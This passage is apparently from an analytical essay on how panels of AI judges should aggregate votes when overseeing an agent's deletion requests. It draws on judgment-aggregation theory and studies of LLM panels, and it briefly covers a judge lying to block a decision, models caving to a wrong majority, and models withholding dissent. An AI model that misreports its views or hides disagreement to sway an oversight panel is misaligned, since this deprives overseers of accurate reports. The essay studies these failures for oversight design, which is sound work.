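Kornhauser and Sager observe that a yes/no vote on a factual question hides how sure each judge is. They imagine policymakers deciding whether to cut car emissions drastically, which makes sense only if dangerous warming is coming and no new technology will prevent it. The same problem can affect the database panel. The table gives each judge's probability that each condition holds and that both hold, assuming the two are independent.

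| | Authorised | Reversible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Judge 2 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Judge 3 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Average for each condition | 55% | 55% | |

For each condition, two judges think it probably holds, so premise-level voting leads to approval. But all three think the deletion probably fails at least one condition. Even judge 1, who would vote yes on both conditions, should vote to reject the deletion. The average probabilities also support rejection, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30.

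Premise-level voting does better with other figures. Suppose judge 1 is 95% sure of each condition, judge 2 is 95% sure of the first and 45% sure of the second, and judge 3 is the reverse. Judges 2 and 3 would still narrowly reject the deletion, but the average for each condition is now about 78%, and the probability of both is about 61%. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that no general claim for either method is safe.

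They are even more sceptical about moral and political questions, where people are often surer of a verdict than of any principle behind it. Someone may be convinced that a law is unjust and still be looking for the best explanation. In their view, a conflict between the verdict and the principle can be a good reason to rethink the principle. Overseers could face a similar situation if they are allowed to depart from the company's policy. If most of them want to stop a deletion that meets every condition in the policy, the policy may be missing one.

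Kornhauser and Sager also think reason-based voting would be unworkable in legislatures. A legislature has no rule for which questions count as its reasons, and it would have to avoid justifying one law by a claim and another by the claim's denial. These practical difficulties are smaller for overseers with a written policy. Like legal doctrine in a court, the policy supplies the questions and specifies how the answers determine the verdict. The company can also keep a list of past rulings on what counts as authorisation or a usable backup.

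### Who chooses the method?

Kornhauser and Sager reject a fixed rule even for courts, where voting on each premise is feasible, and prefer the metavote described earlier. In their 1993 article, they want judges to discuss, among other things, relations between higher and lower courts, a consideration that seems to cover Kennedy's wish to give Arizona a clear mandate.

Other lawyers wanted a fixed rule. David Post and Steven Salop argued that a judge should always do what Kennedy did and accept the majority's answer on any essential step. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, objected to both this and metavotes, and argued that courts should always vote on outcomes. Replying in *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy*, Post and Salop (1996) admitted that they hadn't settled the question but were still unpersuaded that Rogers's solution was better.

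When judges hold a metavote on which method to use, they already know which verdict each method would produce. If they care only about the verdict, the metavote always gives the same result as voting on the verdict directly. In the database example, those who want to reject the deletion would choose verdict-level voting and win by two to one. The metavote can give a different result only if some judges value the reasons enough to accept a verdict they oppose, as Kennedy did. A company running AI overseers could avoid the problem by choosing the method for each type of request in advance.

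### What people prefer

A company that asks people which method is fairer is unlikely to get a stable answer. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, gave 1,092 people in France a case in which seven administrators decide whether to move an employee to a new job that requires two qualities, such as being young and trilingual. Four think the employee is young and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both. Participants rated on a five-point scale which voting method they agreed with more.

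| Job | The two qualities | Share who preferred premise-level voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Often go together | 35% |
| Unwanted | Rarely go together | 42% |
| Much coveted | Often go together | 50% |
| Much coveted | Rarely go together | 52% |

The rest either preferred verdict-level voting or had no preference. More people supported premise-level voting, which gives the employee the job, when the job was desirable. Most people found a single vote on the verdict simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. Perceived simplicity had the largest influence, explaining about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for the job's desirability and 0.5% for how often the qualities go together.

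The framing experiments mentioned earlier tested whether the same person would switch methods. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), 260 people were given seven experts' conflicting opinions and asked whether an employee was "competent and motivated". Voting on each quality gave the answer yes, and 61% chose it. After two unrelated tasks, the same people saw the same pattern of votes on whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated", and only 45% chose the answer that follows from voting on each quality.

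A second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". The verdict-level answer was now yes, and 57% chose it for "competent or motivated" but 44% for "incompetent or unmotivated". In all four versions, most participants chose the answer that was kinder to the employee. Bonnefon suggests that people may pick the method that avoids the mistake they worry about most, perhaps without realising it. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order could have contributed to the effect.

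Participants in these studies answered questions about votes that had already taken place. Taking part may matter more for whether people accept a result. In a 1991 experiment by Kameda, cited by Bonnefon, people who disagreed with their group's judgment accepted it more readily when the group had discussed the separate questions than when it had started from overall verdicts. This may be relevant to panels that include people, but it gives no reason to expect AI judges to behave better under either method.

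### When most of the panel objects

The simplest argument for voting on verdicts is that a panel shouldn't do what most of its members oppose. In the emissions example, two thirds of the community believe it will avoid disaster without drastic cuts. Kornhauser and Sager accept that acting on the other third's view might sometimes be democratically acceptable, but they doubt it could be a general rule.

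*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) describes the view that a group should decide only what to do and leave its members' reasons private. In its example, every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, such as its beauty, its wildlife or its religious importance. Any one reason would be enough to justify protection, but a majority rejects each of them, so voting on the reasons would block a policy that everyone wants. The legislators also don't need to agree on a reason, because doing so makes no difference to the habitat and could offend people who support the policy on other grounds.

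This argument is weaker for AI judges. Legislators represent people who live with the result, and the employees in Pettit's workplace example give up their own pay rise. *Five to Four* (2014) asks what entitles even human judges to decide by majority. It considers three common defences of majority rule, that it is efficient, that it finds the best decision and that it respects people's political equality, and finds it hard to see how any of them justifies majority decisions in courts. Nobody has to respect an AI judge's vote for the sake of equality, so its objection counts only as evidence that the action is wrong. A person on the panel who must answer for the result has a better claim that the panel shouldn't override their verdict.

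Pettit considers a case like the 1986 criminal appeal, in which following the reasons seems wrong. Either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would justify a retrial. Two of the three judges want a retrial, but each ground gets only one vote, so following the reasons would mean denying it. Pettit replies that the group can treat this implausible result as a sign that one of its votes on the grounds was mistaken, or it can treat whether there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession as a single question.

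The second reply loses most of the intended benefit of voting on premises, because a vote on the combined question is just a vote on the verdict. A group that may merge its reasons whenever it dislikes the result isn't bound by them. Pettit's first reply fits his theory better, since a group can revise a finding and still be answerable for the new one. But the group then needs a way to decide which finding to revise.

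The value of accountability also depends on whether anyone can still correct the decision. A company can reverse a wrongful rejection by letting the agent ask again. Once the agent has deleted a table that has no backup, a clear record can help the company improve its judges but can't restore the table. Premise-level voting provides a record of reasons but approves more deletions, and these are the cases where a later challenge is least useful. The record has the least value when nobody will use the reasons again, as when a panel has seconds to stop a runaway process.

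### Auditing and appealing an AI panel's decisions

Pettit's argument applies most directly to bodies, such as promotion committees, that an outside authority has told to decide on stated grounds. A panel of AI overseers that applies a company's policy is such a body, and those outside the panel may use its reasons in several ways after the vote.

An auditor can check a premise-level approval one finding at a time, by looking for the order and testing the backup. If either finding is false, the approval was a mistake, so someone who wants to appeal, such as the table's owner, knows that disproving one is enough.

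In the database example, a verdict-level rejection has no reason that the panel as a whole accepts. This matters most when the company wants to correct the agent. If the company tells the agent that the deletion was unauthorised, two of the three judges think this is false. If it says that the deletion was irreversible, a different two disagree. From either explanation, the agent may learn to ask for permission it already had or to make a backup that already existed.

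Appeals are less of a problem if the company keeps each judge's answers. The agent's operator can then show judge 3 the missing authorisation or give judge 2 better evidence of the backup. Persuading either judge produces a majority for approval. Courts work similarly when judges publish separate opinions. Pettit doubts that this is enough for groups in general, because a group may have too many members to question and can outlast all of them. A three-judge AI panel is small enough to question, but it can still outlast its members. If the company replaces judge 2's model, the new one may not share the old one's standard for backups, so nobody can rely on that standard as the panel's own.

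A premise-level explanation can itself mislead. The log for the approved deletion would read "authorised and reversible, so approved", as if the panel had reasoned that way. Porello points out that only a minority of the judges draws this inference, and in the database example only judge 1 does. Under a rule with three conditions, as in the maintenance window example, the explanation may match no judge's view. The approval then comes from counting votes and applying a rule, and no judge could defend it as its own opinion.

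Pettit could answer that the group is responsible for its findings whether or not any member holds all of them. That is reasonable when outsiders want to know what the panel has committed itself to. But an engineer looking for a faulty judge needs to know which model said what, and a reviewer deciding whether to trust an approval would want to know that two of the three judges opposed it. The log can include both the panel's findings and the judges' individual answers: "authorised, 2 to 1, judge 3 disagreeing; reversible, 2 to 1, judge 2 disagreeing; one judge of three would approve". This shows what each judge answered, though not whether those answers reflect the judge's real grounds. The software already has these answers under premise-level voting, but the company has to ask for them under verdict-level voting.

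## Which rules combine reasons and verdicts?

A company that logs its judges' answers on both the premises and the verdict can use all of them to reach a decision. Some rules count both kinds of answer, while others have a model examine the judges' reasons instead of counting votes. The counting rules apply to any panel, but the experiments were run on panels that check facts, find mistakes in reasoning or solve problems, not on panels that control an agent.

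### Choosing the closest consistent answers

A distance-based rule selects whichever set of answers allowed by the company's policy differs least from the judges' answers. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the questions on which two sets of answers differ. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) credits Pigozzi with introducing such a rule to judgment aggregation in 2006 and analyses a version that Miller and Osherson published in 2009.

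In the database example, the policy allows four sets of answers. The table shows how far each set is from the judges' answers on all three questions, and its last column counts only disagreements about the premises.

| Possible answers for the panel | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total | Premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, reversible, approve | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Authorised, not reversible, reject | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
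| Not authorised, reversible, reject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Not authorised, not reversible, reject | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The majority's answers ("authorised", "reversible" and "reject") would have a total of 3, but the policy rules them out. Three sets of answers tie at 4, so the company needs a tie-breaking rule to decide whether the agent may delete the table. If the company counts only the premises, approval wins. This gives the same result as premise-level voting, because the closest answers on independent premises are always the majority's.

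Counting the verdict as well as the reasons can count one disagreement twice. Judges 1 and 2 disagree only about whether the company could restore the table, but their distance is 2 because that disagreement also changes their verdicts. Duddy and Piggins raised this objection in 2012 and proposed an alternative, which Slavkovik calls the geodesic distance. It is the number of steps from one set of answers to another through consistent sets. Judges 1 and 2 are then one step apart, and judges 2 and 3 are two steps apart. The totals become 2, 3, 3 and 4, the same as in the last column, so the corrected rule also approves the deletion.

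On larger panels, the ordinary Hamming rule often breaks the tie. When the majorities conflict under a two-condition policy, the rule overturns the smallest of the three majorities. Suppose four of nine judges accept both premises, three accept only "authorised" and two accept only "reversible". "Authorised" has seven votes, "reversible" six and "reject" five, so the rule overturns "reject" and the panel approves the deletion. If the numbers are two, four and three instead, "reversible" has the smallest majority, with five votes. The panel then judges the deletion authorised but irreversible and rejects it. Premise-level voting would approve the deletion in both cases, whereas verdict-level voting would reject it in both.

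A company can also change how much the verdict counts. If a disagreement about the verdict counts *w* times as much as one about a premise, the total disagreement in the database example is 2 + 2*w* for approval and 3 + *w* for each of the two closest rejections. Approval wins if *w* is below 1, and rejection wins if it is above 1. The three-way tie occurs only when the verdict has the same weight as each premise.

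Camps and colleagues reach the same decisions on the two nine-judge panels by passing support along logical links. An answer receives at least as much support as the weakest of the answers that together imply it. On the first panel, "approve" starts with four votes, but "authorised" and "reversible" together imply it. This raises its support to six, above the five for "reject". In the database example, every answer and its opposite end up with support from two judges, so the method leaves all three questions undecided. An operator can also set a minimum margin and escalate any request that falls short of it.

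Another of Miller and Osherson's rules rejects the deletion outright. It changes the judges' answers as little as possible, keeping each judge consistent, until the majorities no longer conflict. One change is enough. Either judge 2 stops accepting "authorised" or judge 3 stops accepting "reversible", and both changes lead to rejection, though for different reasons. The change to judge 2's answers matches the lie judge 2 used to block the deletion in the earlier discussion of manipulation. The same votes can produce approval, rejection or a tie, depending on how a rule minimises disagreement.

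Counting the verdict does prevent one serious problem with premise-level voting, which can approve an action that every judge would reject. In the three-condition maintenance window example, where every judge would reject the deletion, approving it has a Hamming total of 6. Rejecting it because one condition fails has a total of only 4, so the rule rejects it, although it can't determine which condition failed.

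Distance-based rules generally remain open to manipulation. If judge 2 falsely answers "not authorised" in the database example, the tie disappears and the panel rejects the deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an all-or-nothing distance, which treats any two different sets of answers as equally far apart, prevents such manipulation. But the three judges in the example all gave different sets of answers, so this distance also produces a three-way tie.

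### Averaging probabilities

Replacing yes/no answers with probabilities doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose two judges assess a deletion, and both treat the premises as independent.

| | Authorised | Reversible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The average of the judges' verdict probabilities is 0.41, but multiplying their average probabilities for the two premises gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference matters if a company's threshold for acting falls between the two. For example, a sabotage monitor might block any action with at least a 30% chance of being both harmful and intended. With the same figures, it would block the action if it averaged the verdicts and allow it if it multiplied the premise averages.

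The gap measures how far the judges' opinions on the two premises move together. If judge *i* gives the premises probabilities *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*, and *p̄* and *q̄* are the averages over *n* judges, then

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *pᵢqᵢ* − *p̄q̄* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*qᵢ* − *q̄*)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the judges' two probabilities. Here each judge is 0.4 from the average on both premises, in the same direction, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The gap is negative when different judges are optimistic about different premises, as in the earlier example of three judges who all thought a deletion probably failed at least one condition. Their average verdict probability was about 18%, against about 30% from the averaged premises. Under a rule like the company's, premise-level voting can be the stricter method with probabilities, but never with yes/no votes.

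Premise-based opinion pooling combines the judges' probabilities for the premises and then derives the probability of the verdict. To derive it, the company has to decide how the premises are related. If two premises each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and 0.25 is correct only if they are independent. The judges' agreement that the premises are independent doesn't settle this. If one judge has read the whole case correctly and the other has misread it, and the company can't tell which, the premises are likely to be true or false together and 0.41 is the better estimate. If the judges' mistakes on the two premises are unrelated, 0.25 is better.

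The pooled verdict also depends on the method of averaging. An operator could take the geometric mean of the judges' odds, which gives more influence to probabilities near 0 or 1. The pooled premises are still 0.5 each, so their product is still 0.25, but the pooled verdict falls from 0.41 to 0.17.

*Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) extends distance-based rules to probabilities by replacing the count of disagreements with the Euclidean distance. When every probability is 0 or 1, this gives the same result as the Hamming rule, so the database example still ends in a three-way tie.

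### Requiring approval at both levels

A cautious company might approve a deletion only if it passes both a vote on the premises and a vote on the verdict. The company's rule requires every premise to hold, so any request that passes the verdict vote also passes the vote on each premise, and requiring both gives the same decisions as voting on the verdict alone. If either of two reasons were enough for a yes, requiring both votes would give the same decisions as voting on the premises alone.

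Under rules such as "at least two of three checks", requiring approval in both the vote on reasons and the vote on verdicts is stricter than using either alone, because each can approve something that the other rejects. Requiring both can also help when AI judges' verdicts don't follow from their own answers. For example, if the judges mark a deletion as irreversible but approve it anyway, the vote on reasons stops it.

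The second vote is also useful for deciding which requests to escalate. The table adds two escalation procedures to the earlier calculation for 1,000 requests and three independent judges of competence 0.7. It leaves out errors by the person who reviews escalated requests.

| Procedure | Escalated | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-level voting | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Verdict-level voting | 0 | 63 | 129 |
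| Escalate if the two methods disagree | 66 | 63 | 96 |
| Escalate unless all three verdicts agree | 498 | 5 | 33 |

Escalating a request to a person when the two methods disagree achieves both the lower wrong-approval rate of verdict-level voting and the lower wrong-rejection rate of premise-level voting. It also uses reviewers' time efficiently, because each method is wrong on about half of the 66 escalated requests, compared with 19% of requests overall. But 159 errors remain, because the two methods often agree on the wrong decision. Escalating every split verdict catches far more errors but sends half of all requests to a person.

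Disagreement between the methods is a weaker warning when judges share errors. In the earlier example of such judges, the methods rarely disagreed, so escalation could catch at most 28 of about 215 errors per 1,000 requests.

### Letting one judge block a decision

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) compared a veto with majority voting on a fact-checking panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The panel read claims with evidence that annotators had collected, and labelled each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labelled the claim "conflicting", but the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

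The panel wrongly took a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. All three judges voted on 27 of these. They agreed on the wrong answer in 14, and in the other 13 two judges outvoted one who had declined to take a side. Xu then tried a rule under which the panel takes a side only if no judge answers "conflicting".

| | Majority vote | Any judge can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims on which the panel took a side | 28 of 150 | 15 of 150 |
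| Conflicting claims labelled "conflicting" | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| One-sided claims labelled correctly | 78 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

The veto prevented 13 unjustified answers but lost 11 correct ones. It couldn't help when all the judges made the same mistake. Xu cautions that nobody independently checked the dataset's labels for conflicting evidence.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common conflicting evidence is. Xu deliberately included many claims with conflicting evidence, but the dataset's development set has only 38 of them and 427 one-sided claims. At the rates in the experiment, a veto would prevent about three unjustified answers on that set and lose about 47 correct ones. The loss is smaller if a veto sends the claim to a person, who can still reach the correct answer, but that person would have many more claims to review.

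A confidence threshold was not a good substitute. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly labelled a one-sided claim. A threshold high enough to stop most of the unjustified answers would also have stopped many correct ones.

Asking directly about the evidence worked better for two newer judges. In a fresh conversation that didn't mention a verdict, Xu asked whether the evidence both supported and contradicted the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases in which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had labelled correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. For two other judges, the question failed checks on whether it measured recognition reliably, so their results are unclear. For Terra and Sonnet, asking about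 a premise often revealed information that had not affected the verdict.

Deriving the verdict mechanically from such answers worked less well. Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide each claim into parts and judge the evidence for each, then used a fixed rule to produce the label. Accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%, because the rule treated a conflict over a minor part the same as one over the main point. The database policy avoids this problem because the company has already decided that both conditions matter. A rubric that a model divides into parts for each case could have the same weakness.

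### Examining the reasons

Votes record the judges' conclusions but not their evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Williamson's proposal to combine the evidence first, form degrees of belief from it, and then make a decision that takes the consequences into account. For the database panel, this would mean pooling the deletion orders and backup records that the judges found, instead of counting how many judges were convinced.

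In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a panel whose judges share their findings. Each judge reads a long solution to a problem and independently lists its faulty steps, with an explanation, a severity rating and quotations as evidence. The panel can then combine these lists in two ways. In consolidation, one model rereads the solution and checks all the findings. In deliberation, a moderator chooses which judge speaks next and asks it to defend or withdraw its claims. The moderator sees the discussion but not the solution, which is meant to stop it from acting as an extra judge.

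The main test used 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Wang and colleagues scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well it found faulty steps without flagging sound ones.

| System | Score | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, consolidation | 80.3 | $6.50 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 82.3 | $12.35 |
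| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 | Not reported |

The best single run of gpt-oss-120b scored about 69, so the panel gained 13 points without using different models. Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus but was cheaper because each token cost much less. A panel of five strong models that included GPT-5.4 reached 84.4, barely above GPT-5.4 alone.

On this task, majority voting scored roughly 9 to 26 points below deliberation across six panels because the judges rarely flagged exactly the same steps. It found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps. When one judge noticed a fault, two judges who hadn't mentioned it could outvote that judge. In the database example, by contrast, judge 3 had at least considered whether the table could be restored before outvoting judge 2. When judges search freely for problems, those who don't mention a problem may simply have overlooked it, so a company shouldn't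 count their silence as a vote that no problem exists.

Flagging every step that any judge had flagged, without any discussion, captured most of the improvement. Deliberation beat this method in only four of the six panels. With the judges held fixed, changing the moderator changed the score by 2.6 to 3.7 points under deliberation and by 6.1 to 6.4 under consolidation. The test scored only whether the panel located the faults, not whether its explanations were accurate.

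Another approach is to examine only the points on which the judges disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange several models' solutions as a tree, in which solutions share a branch until their steps diverge. At each split, an auditing model compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses the better supported branch. They trained the auditor on examples in which the more popular branch was not always right, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

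The system was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting on four sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, it recovered the correct answer 65% of the time. It also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities. At these rates, auditing helps only if there is at least one recoverable mistake for every 24 correct majorities. The gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest models tested, though even these were small models. Auditing also can't recover an answer that no model found.

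For the database panel, an auditor could check only the premises on which the judges disagree. When three judges who are each right 70% of the time split two to one, the majority is no more reliable than a single judge, so the auditor must be right about more than 70% of disputed premises to improve on the vote. If it were right about 85% of them, and each premise were true half the time, the panel's accuracy would rise from 81% to 89%. But about 86% of requests would have at least one disputed premise, too many for a person to audit. A model could audit them, but it might share the judges' mistakes, and it would not check premises that all three judges got wrong, because they would agree on those.

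### When discussion hides dissent

Discussion can correct a mistaken majority only if the judges who disagree speak up. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models when this happens. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see others disagree, and *γ* measures how strongly this moves them towards the correct answer.

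When nearly everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the small share of correct agents by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

This share grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, discussion can help the group only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models on tasks that divided the necessary clues among the agents. They estimated each agent's private answer by asking it separately and promising that nobody else would see the reply. The benefit of discussion generally shrank as agents withheld more dissent relative to the model's threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit, and telling them to value cohesion made groups fail more often. The pattern was clear on two of three additional benchmarks but not on MuSiQue, where agents tended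 to move away from the correct answer when they reconsidered.

Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also made discussion more useful. With reasoning on, agents were more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer, and reasoning models tended to share only clues that supported their own answers. A panel of capable judges can therefore fail to combine its evidence even when its members are willing to disagree.

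Agreement reached through discussion may also be partly superficial. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four models factual questions that required an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. Each model answered alone, then saw three scripted agents give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model's first answer was correct, it switched to the wrong one in anywhere from 8% of cases (Qwen3.5-4B) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B).

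Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity as they gave the wrong answer. In three of the four models, they often found a representation of the original intermediate step, such as Spain, even though the model had joined the majority. When they hid the model's earlier answer from the conversation, they found such representations in all four. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a changed premise, though these findings don't prove that the models still believed their first answers. Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in more often, in 89% of cases rather than 8%. A company that lets its judges discuss a deletion should therefore record each judge's separate answer on each premise beforehand and keep those answers visible to that judge during the discussion. If the judges later agree without citing new evidence, the company can treat the original disagreement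 as unresolved and escalate the request.
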